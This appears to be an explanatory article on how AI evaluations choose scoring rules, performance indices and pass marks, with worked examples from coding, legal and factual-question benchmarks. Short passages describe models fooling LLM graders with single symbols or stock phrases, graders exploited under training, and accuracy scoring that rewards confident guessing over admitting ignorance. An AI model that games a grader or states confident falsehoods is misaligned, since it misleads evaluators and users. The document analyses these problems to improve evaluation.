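# Choosing performance indices and pass marks for tests of AI ability

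## What a performance index is and what it is used to claim

A performance index is a number that summarises how an artificial intelligence (AI) system did on a test. The most familiar example is accuracy, the share of questions that the system answers correctly. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and governments and customers read them when deciding whether to trust it with some kind of work. The number summarises a much longer record of what the system did on each question or job. Someone had to choose how to shorten that record, and a different choice could have turned a good result into a poor one.

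Researchers who test automated vehicles have treated the choice of index as a design problem. In *Artificial intelligence test*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2018) use intelligent vehicles as their example and list setting appropriate evaluation indices among the difficulties of building an intelligence test, along with describing the tasks, checking all the tasks a system may encounter, and designing simulations. Several of them had already proposed a way to combine scenario-based and function-based tests in *Intelligence testing for autonomous vehicles*. *A Theoretical Foundation of Intelligence Testing and Its Application for Intelligent Vehicles* later examined how the number of sampled scenarios relates to the efficiency of testing. Even with good tasks, wide coverage and a faithful simulator, a tester still has to interpret logs of speeds, gaps and collisions. The index determines whether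 a car that finishes every route slowly did better than one that finishes faster but has one near miss.

### From one run to a claim

A *task* is one problem or job in a test, with instructions and a way to judge the result. A *run* is one attempt by a system at one task. The *scoring rule* turns a run into a number, and the *index* combines the numbers from many runs and tasks into one number. The *pass mark* is the lowest index value at which the evaluator says that the system has an ability or meets a standard.

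Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs on its own, can repair faulty software. The evaluator picks ten faulty programs, six with easy faults and four with hard ones, and has the agent attempt each program five times, for a total of fifty runs. After each run, the evaluator tests the resulting program with a set of checks that the agent cannot see. The scoring rule gives 1 if the program passes all the checks and 0 otherwise.

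| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Successful runs out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent succeeded in 34 of its 50 runs, so its average score, the simplest performance index, is 68%. Because this is above the pass mark of 60%, the evaluator reports that the agent can repair faulty software.

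Information is lost at each step from the fifty runs to that sentence. Scoring by pass or fail hides how close the sixteen failed repairs came. Averaging hides that the agent never repaired program 10. The pass mark gives 68% and 98% the same result. The sentence itself leaves out the ten programs and the *test setup* (the prompts, tools, software and limits under which the agent ran). A reader who sees only the sentence will reasonably take it to cover faulty programs in general, which is far more than the arithmetic can establish.

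### Performance and capability

The 68% measures *performance*, which is how well a system did on a given set of tasks under given conditions. *Capability* is what the system could do across conditions. Evaluators have to infer it from performance because nobody observes it directly.

An agent's overall score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on its ability. The agent succeeded in 28 of 30 runs on the easy faults (93%) and in 6 of 20 on the hard ones (30%). If the evaluator had picked three easy faults and seven hard ones, at these success rates the same agent would have scored 0.3 × 93% + 0.7 × 30% = 49% and missed the pass mark. With nine easy faults and one hard one, it would have scored 87%.

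Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, a lecture on how the field tests its systems, writes the average in a form that shows where this dependence comes from:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the system, μ is a task in the set M, E[R(π, μ)] is the system's expected score on that task, and p(μ) is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1, so in the example each program has a weight of one tenth. Whoever designed the test chose the weights, so every average depends on that choice as well as on the system. The lecture also gives worst-case and best-case performance, the lowest and highest expected scores on any task in the set. These need no weights, but each depends on a single task. For the coding agent they are 0 and 1, which is hardly more informative than the average.

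A system's capability should not change when the weights given to test items change. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Evaluation*, give the example of a system that can handle simple negation. Adding many double negations to the test may lower its score, but the system can still handle simple negation. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses the example of a test made up of mazes. A performance-oriented evaluator reports the percentage of mazes that a system solved, whereas a capability-oriented evaluator might report the largest maze that it solves reliably. Burden grants that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50% on the same test. But if the mazes were trivial, neither system may be much good, and two systems that both score 99% may differ in ways that the test is too easy to reveal.

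Even a claim about performance alone can mean two things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. For the coding agent, the best estimate of both is 68%, but the uncertainty differs. If the claim concerns only these ten programs, the uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. The standard error is about 4.9 points, which gives a rough 95% margin of 10 points either way. If the claim concerns faulty programs of this sort in general, the choice of these ten adds to the uncertainty. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the ten programs' scores, 0.37, divided by √10, or about 11.6 points, and the margin grows to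 23 points. The pass mark of 60% is well within that margin. NIST notes that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Inferring capability from performance is harder still, because it requires some knowledge of what makes a task difficult for the system. Difficulty labels assigned by people may be a poor guide. When NIST analysed the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the difficulty that the models had with a question was only weakly related to the difficulty that its writer had assigned. The evaluator's labels of "easy" and "hard" for faults might be no more reliable. Averages also do little to predict the result on the next case. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the usual performance-oriented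 approach has shown limited power to predict success on individual problems, even within the benchmark.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that failing a task does not necessarily mean the agent lacks the underlying competence. It may have misread the instructions for program 10, or run out of time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that most of the capabilities evaluators care about are theoretical properties, so evaluators have to argue for them from scores. It looks for standards for these arguments in validity theory, which deals with inferring hidden traits from test results. On that view, a score of 68% is a measurement that supports, to some degree, the hypothesis that the agent can repair faulty software.

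### Tasks, abilities and intelligence

How much an evaluator needs to infer about a system's abilities depends partly on the system. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, contrasts task-oriented evaluation with ability-oriented evaluation, which characterises a system by its cognitive abilities rather than by the tasks its designers built it to solve. The earlier lecture recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. An evaluator can treat a program that only sorts parcels as a black box as long as it sorts them well. If an assistant will receive jobs nobody listed in advance, the evaluator needs some grounds for expecting it to succeed at them. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. In this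 scheme, tasks are measuring instruments and abilities are constructs, which are quantities that a theory posits to explain the scores.

The history of AI gives good reason to distinguish a test score from the ability it is used to claim. Computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s but, as Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, they took another twenty years to reach human level at Go, and with a completely different approach. Success at chess had been little evidence of ability at Go. The 2014 lecture gives an example from IQ tests. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that averaged 96 across twelve IQ tests, close to the human norm of 100, with individual results from 59 to 112.5. They had built it around kinds of question they had seen beforehand, and they stated plainly that it was not intelligent.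 The scores were correct, but inferring ability from them, which works reasonably well for people, did not work for the program.

*Just aware enough* (2026) objects that the division between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation does not map neatly onto artificial systems in practice. For example, the same language model may do one narrow job for a bank and many different tasks for a member of the public. In the lecture, Hernández-Orallo gave the scarcity of general systems as one reason why task-oriented tests had seemed sufficient, but that reason no longer applies.

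Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, accept broad evaluation but object to saying that it measures "intelligence". They argue that researchers across several disciplines have failed to agree on what the word means, and that tests said to measure it predict little of practical use. For example, models that score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that grew out of François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, do not necessarily score higher on LMArena, a benchmark of human preference. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead, meaning expected performance across a wide range of tasks, together with how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty.

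The evidence from LMArena is weaker than it looks, because a disagreement between two indices does not show which one is wrong. The clustering measure can also rate a stronger system as less general. As Dhar and colleagues define it, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder gets a generality of 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 gets only 0.43. Their complaint about the word still holds despite these problems, and an evaluator who claims that a system "repairs faults of this kind" instead of "is intelligent" loses no claim that the runs could have supported.

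### What a system can do, what it does reliably, and how it compares with people

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they run anything, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. In one example, a firm uses software to pick job candidates. If the firm fears missing strong candidates, it should give priority to recall, the share of strong candidates that the software picks. If it fears wasting time on weak ones, it should prefer precision, the share of the software's picks who are strong. Different claims about what AI systems can do also need different measures, and the fifty runs of the coding agent give a different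 result for each claim.

Some claims concern what a system can do at its best. The agent repaired nine of the ten programs at least once, so an index for such a claim is 90%. Evaluators who worry about misuse often need this figure, since a single success at a dangerous task may be enough to cause harm. To find the upper bound, an evaluator may adjust the prompts between rounds of runs, which the network's guidance accepts if the evaluator documents each change. The guidance also warns that too little effort leaves abilities undiscovered, while too much tuning to one test can overfit. A genuine success shows that the system can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform certain dangerous tasks, because results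 depend so heavily on the prompt and the test examples.

Other claims concern what a system does reliably. The agent repaired only four programs in all five runs, and this 40% is below the pass mark it cleared on the other two measures. A customer who plans to submit each program once and use whatever comes back should care more about this number than about the 90%. The average is not a substitute, because models can have similar averages on two sets of questions but be less consistent on one of them. NIST describes two such sets, one about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid, on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same question and their results varied more between questions, so a user could learn which table questions to keep away from a model. That would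 help less with the logical arguments, where more of the variation was between attempts at the same question. A test used to support a claim of reliability should also resemble the conditions of use, so it should leave out prompts that no ordinary user would write.

A third kind of claim compares a system with people. Such comparisons go back to the Turing test and need a *human baseline*, the measured result of people on the same tasks. Suppose working programmers repaired 75% of the same ten programs, with one attempt at each. The agent's average of 68% is below that. Its 90% looks superhuman only because the agent had five attempts at each program and the programmers had one. The claim also depends on which people are included. Hernández-Orallo reports a scale on which "super-human" means better than most humans and "strong super-human" means better than all of them, so adding a single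 expert to the comparison could move a system from one to the other.

A test that works for people may measure something else in a machine, as the 2003 IQ program showed. Burden gives the opposite example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, in part because it cannot read. The human baseline is also uncertain. The network recommends baselines that are themselves statistically robust, and if the 75% came from four programmers, the agent's seven-point deficit might disappear if four others were tested.

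## Scoring one attempt by pass or fail, partial credit or a continuous measure

All sixteen failed runs count the same in the coding agent's average of 68%. Some may have produced a program that passed all but one of the hidden checks, and others a program that would not start. The scoring rule determines whether that difference affects the score.

Evaluators mostly use three kinds of rule. An *all-pass* rule gives a run 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *Partial credit* gives a run that meets only some of the requirements a score between 0 and 1, most simply the share it meets. A *continuous measure* records a quantity, such as the speed of a repaired program or the *edit distance*, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the system's answer into the correct one. A repaired program that passes nine of its ten checks and runs twice as fast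 as before scores 0 under the all-pass rule, 0.9 under partial credit and 2 on a measure of speedup.

### What each rule suits and what it hides

All-pass scoring suits the claim that someone could use the result as it stands. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, chose it for a benchmark of law firm work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, in which an agent reviews the documents for a fictional $458 million acquisition and drafts a memorandum for the board. The task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, and a memorandum that meets only 56 of them gets no credit. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that runs 120 of Harvey's tasks, uses the all-pass rate as its main metric because it reflects the standard of professional legal work. That is reasonable for this use, since a memorandum that omits one serious liability can mislead a board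 however good the rest is.

All-pass scoring gives a memorandum with one omission the same score as a blank page. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, wanted the benchmark to show where agents can do all, some or none of a task, but the all-pass rate alone cannot distinguish "some" from "none".

Vals AI, another firm that tests models on Harvey's tasks, publishes both scores. Four of its results show how far apart they can be:

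| Model | Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

These models do nearly all of the work as measured by the middle column, but by the right-hand column even the best produces a finished document about one time in four. The 96.3% probably overstates how much work Gemini 4 Argon would save a lawyer, who has to check every criterion because they don't know in advance which ones the model has missed.

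The ranking changes too. Among the eight models for which Vals AI lists both scores, Muse Ember comes fifth on criteria and second on tasks. This can happen because the share of requirements met does not show whether failures are spread across many runs or concentrated in a few. For example, two agents could each meet an average of 90% of ten requirements. If the first misses one requirement in every run, its all-pass rate is 0%. If the second meets all ten in nine runs out of ten and none in the tenth, its all-pass rate is 90%. Partial credit rates them equally, but a customer who needs finished work should want only the second agent.

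Partial credit is more useful for comparing systems that rarely finish anything, or for tracking progress on a job that is still too hard, but someone must decide how much each requirement counts. Scoring by the share of requirements met treats a formatting slip and a missed liability alike, so benchmark designers often mark some requirements as critical. *Mind2Web 2*, an earlier benchmark, gave no credit if any critical requirement failed, and otherwise averaged the non-critical ones. *PPT-Eval* (2026), in which agents edit PowerPoint slides, found that this rule often ignored real progress. Its own formula gives some credit to an agent that added a missing circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and left a related diagram out of date. The formula also limits the penalty for failing non-critical requirements to 0.3. The paper's justification is that the scores fit intuitive judgments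 of how complete a piece of work is.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, scores an attempt as zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement, however much else it got right. It reports both the average score and the rate of full passes, so readers can see how much of a model's average comes from attempts that did not fully pass.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

An all-pass score, which counts a task as passed only if every step succeeds, does not rise evenly as the steps become more reliable. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰. The expected number of errors is 10 × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

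| Success rate per step | All ten steps succeed | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

On a task with ten independent steps, raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 removes one expected error and adds 24 points to the all-pass rate. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 removes slightly less than one expected error but adds 56 points. When accuracy is low, improvement barely changes the all-pass rate. A system that gets each step right half the time completes about one task in a thousand, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 tasks.

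Steps are seldom independent in practice. Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of criteria, so if its failures were independent, it would complete a task with 57 criteria 12% of the time. It actually completes 27.1% of Harvey's tasks. Some tasks may have fewer criteria, but the gap also suggests that its failures cluster in particular tasks.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about how language models improve. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to *emergent abilities*, which they defined as abilities absent in small models but present in large ones. On some tasks, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then suddenly rose. This worried people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

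Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the probability that a model with N parameters gets one token right is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0,

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance of an exact match is about p(N)^L, while the expected edit distance is about L × (1 − p(N)). On the usual plot, with model size on a logarithmic scale, the first curve stays near zero and then shoots up. The second falls steadily.

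They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by scoring the same answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size, while edit distance improved smoothly. They then generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models were above chance on accuracy, which the earlier tests had been too small to show.

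For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. This figure would be stronger evidence if it were reported with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scoring rules. In a more direct test, they rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the actual outcome, and the jumps disappeared. They also created apparent jumps where nobody had reported any, by taking image classifiers that improved smoothly on single images and giving credit only when they labelled several images correctly.

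Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption of independent errors is false, and they did not claim that abilities never emerge. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but doubted that this made them unimportant. Wei argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance is a particularly odd way to award partial credit, since 98 is also one digit away from 38. Wei also objected that on a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, even the cross-entropy loss bent sharply. This loss is a continuous measure that is high when a model gives the correct text a low probability.

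Later experiments supported the factual objection. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed around 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then it climbed. The probability that the models gave to the correct option followed the same pattern. The Brier score supports the objection less clearly, because it began to fall, which is an improvement, while the loss was still above 2.2. Du and colleagues argue that such a fall need not mean better performance on the task. Their curves show a flat stretch followed by a gradual rise, so they support the claim that the rise is hard to predict from the flat part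 more than the claim that it is sudden.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models whose training differed only in its random starting conditions. On an addition task, the models' exact-match scores fell into separate clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's loss on its worst token, so thresholds in the scoring could not be the only cause.

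The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps can also miss them. It divides the range of a model family's scores by the typical size of a step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, with a median of 10, so the statistic is the range of 85 divided by 10, or 8.5. That is below the cut-off for emergence, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

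*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice results, but there is now more evidence. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a set of experiments on 25 collections of training text, in which continuous measures made results on five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target computing power. An evaluator who wants early warning of an ability therefore has good reason to record a continuous measure, even if the final claim will be based on passes.

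### Continuous measures at the top of the scale

Pass-or-fail scoring can fail to separate strong systems, because improvement beyond the pass mark earns nothing. Partial credit also has a ceiling, since a run can't do better than meeting all its requirements. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines this effect on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with open-ended scores. When a pass meant matching the median human contestant, the top ten models were statistically tied, even though nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. The models remained tied when results below the median earned partial credit, but separated into three groups when results above it earned credit too.

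Raising the pass mark helped little, because each mark distinguished systems only within a narrow range of ability. When Dong and colleagues required a run to match the contest winner, the newer top ten split into two groups, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every task.

They propose a score with room above the reference result. A run that fails a basic check of validity gets 0, so a fast program that gives wrong answers earns nothing. Otherwise the score is

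s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. J is the quantity that the run achieved, J_base is a baseline, and J_ref is a good human or expert result. Suppose a program takes 8 seconds and an expert has cut this to 4. A system that also reaches 4 seconds scores 1, one that reaches 2 seconds scores 2, and one that reaches 1 second scores 3. The logarithm gives each halving of the time the same credit. The maximum stops one spectacular result from dominating the average.

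A continuous measure can show large differences between models that all pass. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent had to speed up a financial calculation. Three models passed in every run, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. The exact figures are uncertain because each model had only three runs. Pass or fail is the better score for a user who only needs the calculation to finish within a fixed time, since that user may not care about the difference.

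Many tasks have no continuous quantity to record. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a number with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks among the 80 they sampled from three other benchmarks. Giving extra credit for results above the reference also brought no benefit on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass-or-fail scoring still separated the leading models.

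### The same verdicts, combined differently

Rescoring completed runs is the easiest way to see how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) assembled 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks for AI agents in *Messier*. Three of the benchmarks, all about office and professional work, had several checks per task. For these, Krsteski and colleagues kept every verdict fixed and compared the all-pass rate with a soft score, equal to the share of checks passed, and with a rule that counts a run as successful if it passes at least half of its checks. The last column gives the rank correlation between agents' all-pass and soft scores, where 1 means the same order.

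| Benchmark | Agents | All-pass | Soft score | At least half | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal benchmark | 5 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

On Harvey's tasks, pass-or-fail scoring makes the work look like almost total failure, while the soft score, the average share of checks passed, makes it look like success in three runs out of ten. For every run that passed outright, nearly fifty others passed at least 80% of their checks and still scored zero under pass-or-fail scoring. The soft score of 29.3% does not describe a typical run either. About 70% of runs passed fewer than half of their checks, and given the overall average, those runs can have passed no more than about a fifth of their checks on average. The soft score combines a minority of fairly complete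 documents with a majority that contained very little of what the task required.

The five agents ranked almost the same on both scores. The correlation was 0.975, which is the value when two neighbours tie on one score and the rankings otherwise agree. Krsteski and colleagues caution that they compared few agents, and later results from Vals AI are a reason to take this seriously. The rank correlation between the two scores for its eight models is 0.83. Those models were within 1.7 points of one another on criteria met, so small differences in how their failures clustered were enough to change their order.

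### The same answers, graded differently

Changing the grader can distort results more than changing how its verdicts are combined. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, introduced IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, and scored the same answers from twelve language models in three ways. The first, a strict rule, matched the text and numbers in each answer against a reference. The second used a small language model, phi4-mini, as the judge for all but the yes-or-no questions. The third accepted an answer if either the strict rule or the judge did, so the judge could only add passes.

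| Model | Strict | Judge only | Strict or judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 89.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth to first when the judge replaced the strict rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the same score but fell from first place because nine other models overtook it. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with so few models.

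DeepSeek-R1-Distill moved furthest in the rankings. It came last under strict scoring, with 305 correct answers. The judge accepted 93 of the 99 failures it reviewed, which raised the total to 398 and tied the model for first place. But the judge also rejected 23 answers that strict scoring had accepted. Subtracting those leaves 375 correct answers and a tie for seventh. The model therefore rises from last to first only if the scoring counts the judge's acceptances and ignores its rejections.

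Both scores behind that jump are uncertain. When Pall reran eleven of the models with a common limit on answer length and some changes of provider, DeepSeek-R1-Distill's strict score rose by 10.6 points and it came second. The rescued answers are also doubtful. Pall reviewed answers on which phi4-mini and an earlier judge had disagreed, including fourteen from this model. Phi4-mini had accepted ten of the fourteen, and Pall rejected seven of those ten. Because these answers were selected for being disputed, the error rate among all 93 is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

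Small changes to the judge's instructions also affected scores. When the judge was told to require exact numbers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 95.6% on the judge's verdict alone and tied for second. Its score was lower, at 92.4%, when the judge was told to allow rounding within 1%. A more lenient instruction should never lower a score, so the judge was evidently not applying the rule consistently.

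The contrast with *Messier* comes from what each study held fixed. Krsteski and colleagues combined one set of verdicts in different ways. An agent that passes an additional check can only gain on the soft score and can never lose on the all-pass score, so the two tend to move together. Pall changed the verdicts themselves, and nothing forces two graders to agree about which answers are right. Let a be the share of a system's answers that are truly correct, r the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score is

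m = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w.

If the grader rejects the same fraction r of correct answers and accepts the same fraction w of wrong answers for every system, and r + w is less than 1, its errors narrow the gaps between scores but preserve their order. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and another 75%. With r = 10% and w = 5%, they score 73% and about 69%. Now suppose the better system writes its answers in an unusual format and the grader rejects 20% of its correct answers. Its score drops to 65%, below the other system's.

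Something like this seems to have happened on IndiaFinBench. The judge accepted between 80% and 94% of the answers that the strict rule had failed, depending on the model, and the models' scores were close enough that such differences could change their ranking. Pall found cases in which a model wrote "50%" where the reference had "fifty per cent". The length of a failed answer did not predict whether the judge would accept it, once he had controlled for the type of task and the model.

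### How automatic graders go wrong

Rule-based graders tend to reject correct answers, while language-model graders tend to accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two on one model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based grader wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. One of the rejected answers was 0.028672, which equals the reference answer, 448/15625. The language-model grader wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, including one that altered the problem and left the final-answer box empty. The rule-based grader therefore understated the model's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, and the language-model grader overstated it by 17.4.

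Model-based graders can also be too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites one that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The review also describes attempts to fool graders, in which Llama-3-70B accepted answers consisting of a single symbol, or a stock phrase that usually opens a line of reasoning, 80.6% of the time on average. Tests written as computer code make errors too. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, Dong and colleagues found that these errors were larger than the gaps between neighbouring agents at the top.

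*Bank-World* shows that changing the judge can change which model leads on partial credit. In tasks with several rounds of conversation, the model Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both judges. On average score, Opus led when the model Sol was the judge, but Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566 when Opus itself was the judge. The differences in these tasks were too small to establish a real leader, so the reversal mainly shows that a lead of that size is weak evidence that one model is better.

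*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based graders reject more correct answers as the models under test become stronger. Model-based graders were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit when a model was trained against them. The study recommends using rules where they are both precise and complete, and otherwise adding a model to recover correct answers the rules miss. The strict-or-judge method on IndiaFinBench combines the two in this way, but the model it ranked first had doubtful answers that the rules had rejected and the judge accepted. Evaluators who use such a combination should have people check a sample of these recovered answers separately for each system, because an average error rate across systems would not show whether the grader favours one of them.

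## Scoring answers that may be declined or given with a stated confidence

Every scoring rule described so far gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. That does little harm when the task is to repair a program and checks will catch a bad repair. It matters more for questions of fact, because a user often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and would rather hear that the system does not know.

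### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Abstention* means declining to answer. Plain accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a system has no idea what 1,000 people's birthdays are. If it guesses them all, it will get about three right and state about 997 false birthdays, but its accuracy will be about 0.3 percentage points higher than that of a system that abstained every time.

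In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, prove that on any test that marks answers only right or wrong, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Some answer must be right, so whatever the test-taker believes, at least one answer has a positive chance of scoring 1, while an abstention has none. The researchers think this helps to explain why language models still *hallucinate*, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods. Developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so a method that makes a model admit ignorance more often tends to look like a change for the worse.

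The proof is trivial, as they acknowledge, so the argument depends on how many influential benchmarks score answers this way. They examined ten from four leaderboards. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably fall in the lower range.

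The survey's ten benchmarks from mid-2025 are a small sample, though they include several of those that developers quote most, such as GPQA and SWE-bench. Because the survey only lists scoring rules, it shows what the scores reward but not how much of language models' guessing comes from that reward.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the earlier paper, gives an example of two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

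| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy, o4-mini scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini, but it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. The earlier lead of o4-mini therefore came from its willingness to guess rather than greater knowledge.

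OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, however much models learn, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model can still avoid hallucinating on those questions by abstaining.

### Penalising errors at a stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. They would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated *confidence target*, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

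This penalty makes t the break-even point. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t.

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
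| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. The formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, as the 2026 version correctly states. An evaluator who used the 2 would be telling models to answer when their confidence is above 75% while rewarding them for answering above 67%.

Suppose two systems are given the same 100 questions. System A gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 40. System B answers all of them and gets 67 right and 33 wrong. A system's *net score* is the number right minus the penalty times the number wrong.

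| Index | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (no penalty) | 55 | 67 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 50 | 34 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | 40 | −32 |

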